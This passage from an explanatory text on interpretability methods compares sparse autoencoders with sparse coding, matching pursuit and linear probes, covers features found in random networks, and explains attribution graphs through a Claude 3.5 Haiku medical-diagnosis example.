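To measure the gap between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and other encoding methods, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features, three of them active at a time, and compressed each example into eight numbers. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, the codes from sparse coding correlated with the true ones over 10% better than an SAE's did. A multilayer encoder also outperformed the SAE, by slightly more in a larger test with 1,000 features than in the small one.

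They then compared three methods on GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each of 500 random features per method, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the feature. The last column gives the median F1 score for these predictions, where 1 is perfect.

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active features per token | Score for explanations |
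|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (SAE) | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| Two layers | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | about 18.6 | about 0.6 |

The encoder with an extra layer was clearly better, but sparse coding was not, even though it should close the gap most fully. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the sparse coding result to an implementation they had not tuned for this scale, and they cannot yet explain why the extra layer helps. Bricken's group had preferred simple encoders because a powerful one might find features that the transformer doesn't use. Powerful alignment maps have a similar problem, since they can find any algorithm in any network.

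### Matching pursuit

Two papers from 2025 narrow the gap by unrolling matching pursuit, an older algorithm that builds up a code one feature at a time. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the steps. The encoder compares what remains of the activations with every direction, selects the best match, subtracts its contribution and repeats the procedure on the remainder. The table follows it for the text about pregnancy and high blood pressure. (The first choice is a tie, which the table settles in favour of pregnancy.)

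| Step | Feature selected | Code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | Pregnancy | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.75 |
| 2 | High blood pressure | (0.5, 0.75, 0) | 0.19 |
| 3 | Pregnancy | (0.875, 0.75, 0) | 0.05 |
| 4 | High blood pressure | (0.875, 0.94, 0) | 0.01 |

The code approaches (1, 1, 0), and the error never rises.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, tested this design, MP-SAE, on artificial data with 20 features in a two-level tree, where three of the 11 parents had three children each. Two standard autoencoders confused children with their parents. A third type, built for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure as long as features on the same level did not overlap too much.

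On four trained vision models, MP-SAE also reconstructed activations better than the standard designs with the same number of active features. Its error kept falling when Costa and colleagues allowed more active features than in training, while the error of a TopK autoencoder could rise. They present MP-SAE as a tool for studying hierarchical features, not as a superior autoencoder for every purpose, and their results for language models are preliminary. Matching pursuit chooses features greedily, so an early wrong choice can degrade the rest of the code.

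### Comparison with simple probes

Better reconstruction matters to a hospital only if the features help with some task. Researchers had reported successes, such as removing a bias from a classifier and finding misaligned features in a model that predicts people's preferences. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, note that each study examined a single case and some did not use strong comparison methods.

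Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes to recognise concepts from labelled examples when the examples were few, the classes were very unequal in size, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. If SAE features match human concepts, a classifier that uses them should need less evidence to find the right feature.

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features performed best on some individual datasets, but in a fairer test, Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain from adding SAEs to a set of good simple methods. SAEs also seemed promising at first for exposing spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe a repeated pattern in which promising results disappeared once they found a strong baseline. They add that better reconstruction may be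 a poor guide to usefulness.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind came to a similar conclusion in 2025. They trained detectors for harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are weighted sums of the raw activations and take very little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

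Probes are also limited, because someone must first choose the concept and collect labelled examples. Lindsey and colleagues argue that simple tools such as probes may be enough to test a hypothesis, but that finding one will often be harder. Kantamneni and colleagues leave open whether SAEs are useful for other tasks. The negative results are therefore evidence against using SAEs to detect known concepts, but much weaker evidence against using them for exploration.

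### Features in random networks

More fundamentally, the features may not reflect anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues fitted SAEs to transformers with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained transformers.

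A language model can accurately describe features in a sparse dictionary even when the dictionary was fitted to an untrained network with random weights. One likely reason is that even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time. The dictionary can then contain a feature for the word "heart", although the network has learned nothing about hearts. A high average score for the accuracy of these descriptions therefore cannot show that training produced the features. Steering and other interventions are better evidence.

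A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well without finding the true features. In the two-dimensional example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) rebuilds every possible pair of activations exactly, with at most two active features, but only (1, 0) is a true feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same problem on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

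*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* traces another fault to the assumption that features occur independently. The usual penalty builds in this assumption because it applies to each feature separately, whatever else is active. In medical texts, for example, pregnancy and preeclampsia are not independent.

The evidence from vision transformers is more favourable. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) fitted SAEs to every layer of three models. Sixteen people without expertise in interpretability, who did not know which they were looking at, judged the features clearer than raw units. The researchers also selected small sets of features (circuits) and measured what share of the score for an image's class remained when they set everything else to typical values. The table gives this share as a percentage, averaged over circuit sizes.

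| What the circuit contains | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Selected units | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Selected features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Features are clearly better building blocks than units for these three models. A comparison with a random dictionary would show how much of the advantage comes from learning the right directions.

Few researchers doubt that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce features people can label. In 2026, researchers still disagree about whether those features are the ones the model computes with, and about when an SAE is worth the resources it requires.

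### Attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but an account of a recommendation also has to say how one feature leads to another. Attribution graphs, the method behind the study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, do this for one prompt at a time. The replacement model behind them uses a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the outputs of the feed-forward layers, whereas an SAE rebuilds its own input. *Circuit Tracing* gives its equations for layer ℓ:

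a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ)),

ŷ(ℓ) = the sum of W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k) over all layers k up to ℓ.

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, a(ℓ) lists the feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the estimated output of the feed-forward layer. A feature can contribute to every later layer, which shortens the chains a reader has to follow.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token on average. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for a smaller 18-layer model. When a transcoder replaced the smaller model's feed-forward layers, the model predicted the same next token as before on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or was very confident about.

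To study one prompt, the researchers add the missing part back as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. They also freeze attention and normalisation, as Golden did. The replacement then exactly reproduces the model's output on that prompt, and each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier nodes. A link's strength is the earlier feature's activation times the weight between the two features.

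Suppose a feature for preeclampsia has a threshold of 1 and receives 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 from pregnancy, 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 from high blood pressure and −0.2 from an error node. The total is 2.3, so the feature is active. Removing high blood pressure would leave 1.4 and keep it active, while removing pregnancy would leave 0.7 and switch it off. Researchers can test predicted links like these on the original model.

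Full graphs can have millions of links, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This usually reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the explained share of behaviour by about 20%.

A replacement that agrees exactly with the original on one prompt may still work differently. *Circuit Tracing* compares the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the measured effect of removing the first feature, and reports a rank correlation of 0.72. When the researchers disturbed the activations in both networks, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

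### The difference from a graphical model

An attribution graph looks like the tree of condition, rise and alarm in the first section, but its nodes and links represent different things. Each node in the tree is a variable with a probability for each value, whereas each node in an attribution graph is an activation that the prompt has already determined. A link in an attribution graph is the amount that one activation adds to another. The 2.3 in the example is not a probability or a log-odds, so its calibration cannot be checked against patient records.

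Evidence in a graphical model also updates probabilities in both causal directions. Hearing the alarm raises the probability of the condition, even though the condition comes first in the causal order. In an attribution graph, by contrast, changing a later feature has no effect on earlier ones. Each prompt also needs a new attribution graph, whereas the same tree is used for all patients.

### A model recommends a question

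Lindsey and colleagues described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku and had it name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The patient was a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, which the prompt did not mention.

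The graph contained a plausible route to this answer. Features for the patient's condition and symptoms activated a group of features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further signs of the disease, including the two in the model's answers. A second group of features represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can also cause pain in that place.

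If this account is right, suppressing the preeclampsia features should change the recommendation. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them in the original model, the features for other signs of preeclampsia switched off, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder disorders.

The new answer is the most convincing part of the result, because random damage could also have removed "visual disturbances" but would be unlikely to produce a sensible question about the other diagnosis in the graph. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring their effects, so they could not fit the groups to the outcome. However, the intervention was strong, because it set features to a negative multiple of their original values and not just to zero. The result therefore shows that these features can control the answer, but not exactly how much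 they contributed in the undisturbed model.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the case as a simple one with textbook symptoms, and warn against trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. In a less clear case, a man had fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model recommended asking about chest pain. As expected, features for heart failure received input from his symptoms. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, also supported the answer but received only weak input from anything he had reported. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other.

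### Recommendations that the graphs do not explain

The published cases come from the quarter or so of prompts for which the method gave a satisfying account. Reconstruction errors explain some of the failures. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters, the model refused, but the graph consisted almost entirely of error nodes at the words of the request, so it could not show what had triggered the refusal.

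Frozen attention causes other failures. *Circuit Tracing* describes a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model correctly chose option B, and the graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows the letter B. The graph left out the important step, finding the option with the right year, because the model did this through attention. A hospital that asked a model to choose between treatments A, B and C could get an explanation that also leaves out how the model picked the treatment.

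The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model can give an answer because a feature is inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. Features for a known name were weakly active, and when the team suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

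The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. A doctor who wants to know why a model did not recommend a referral would need a similar comparison, for instance with a nearly identical patient for whom it recommended one.
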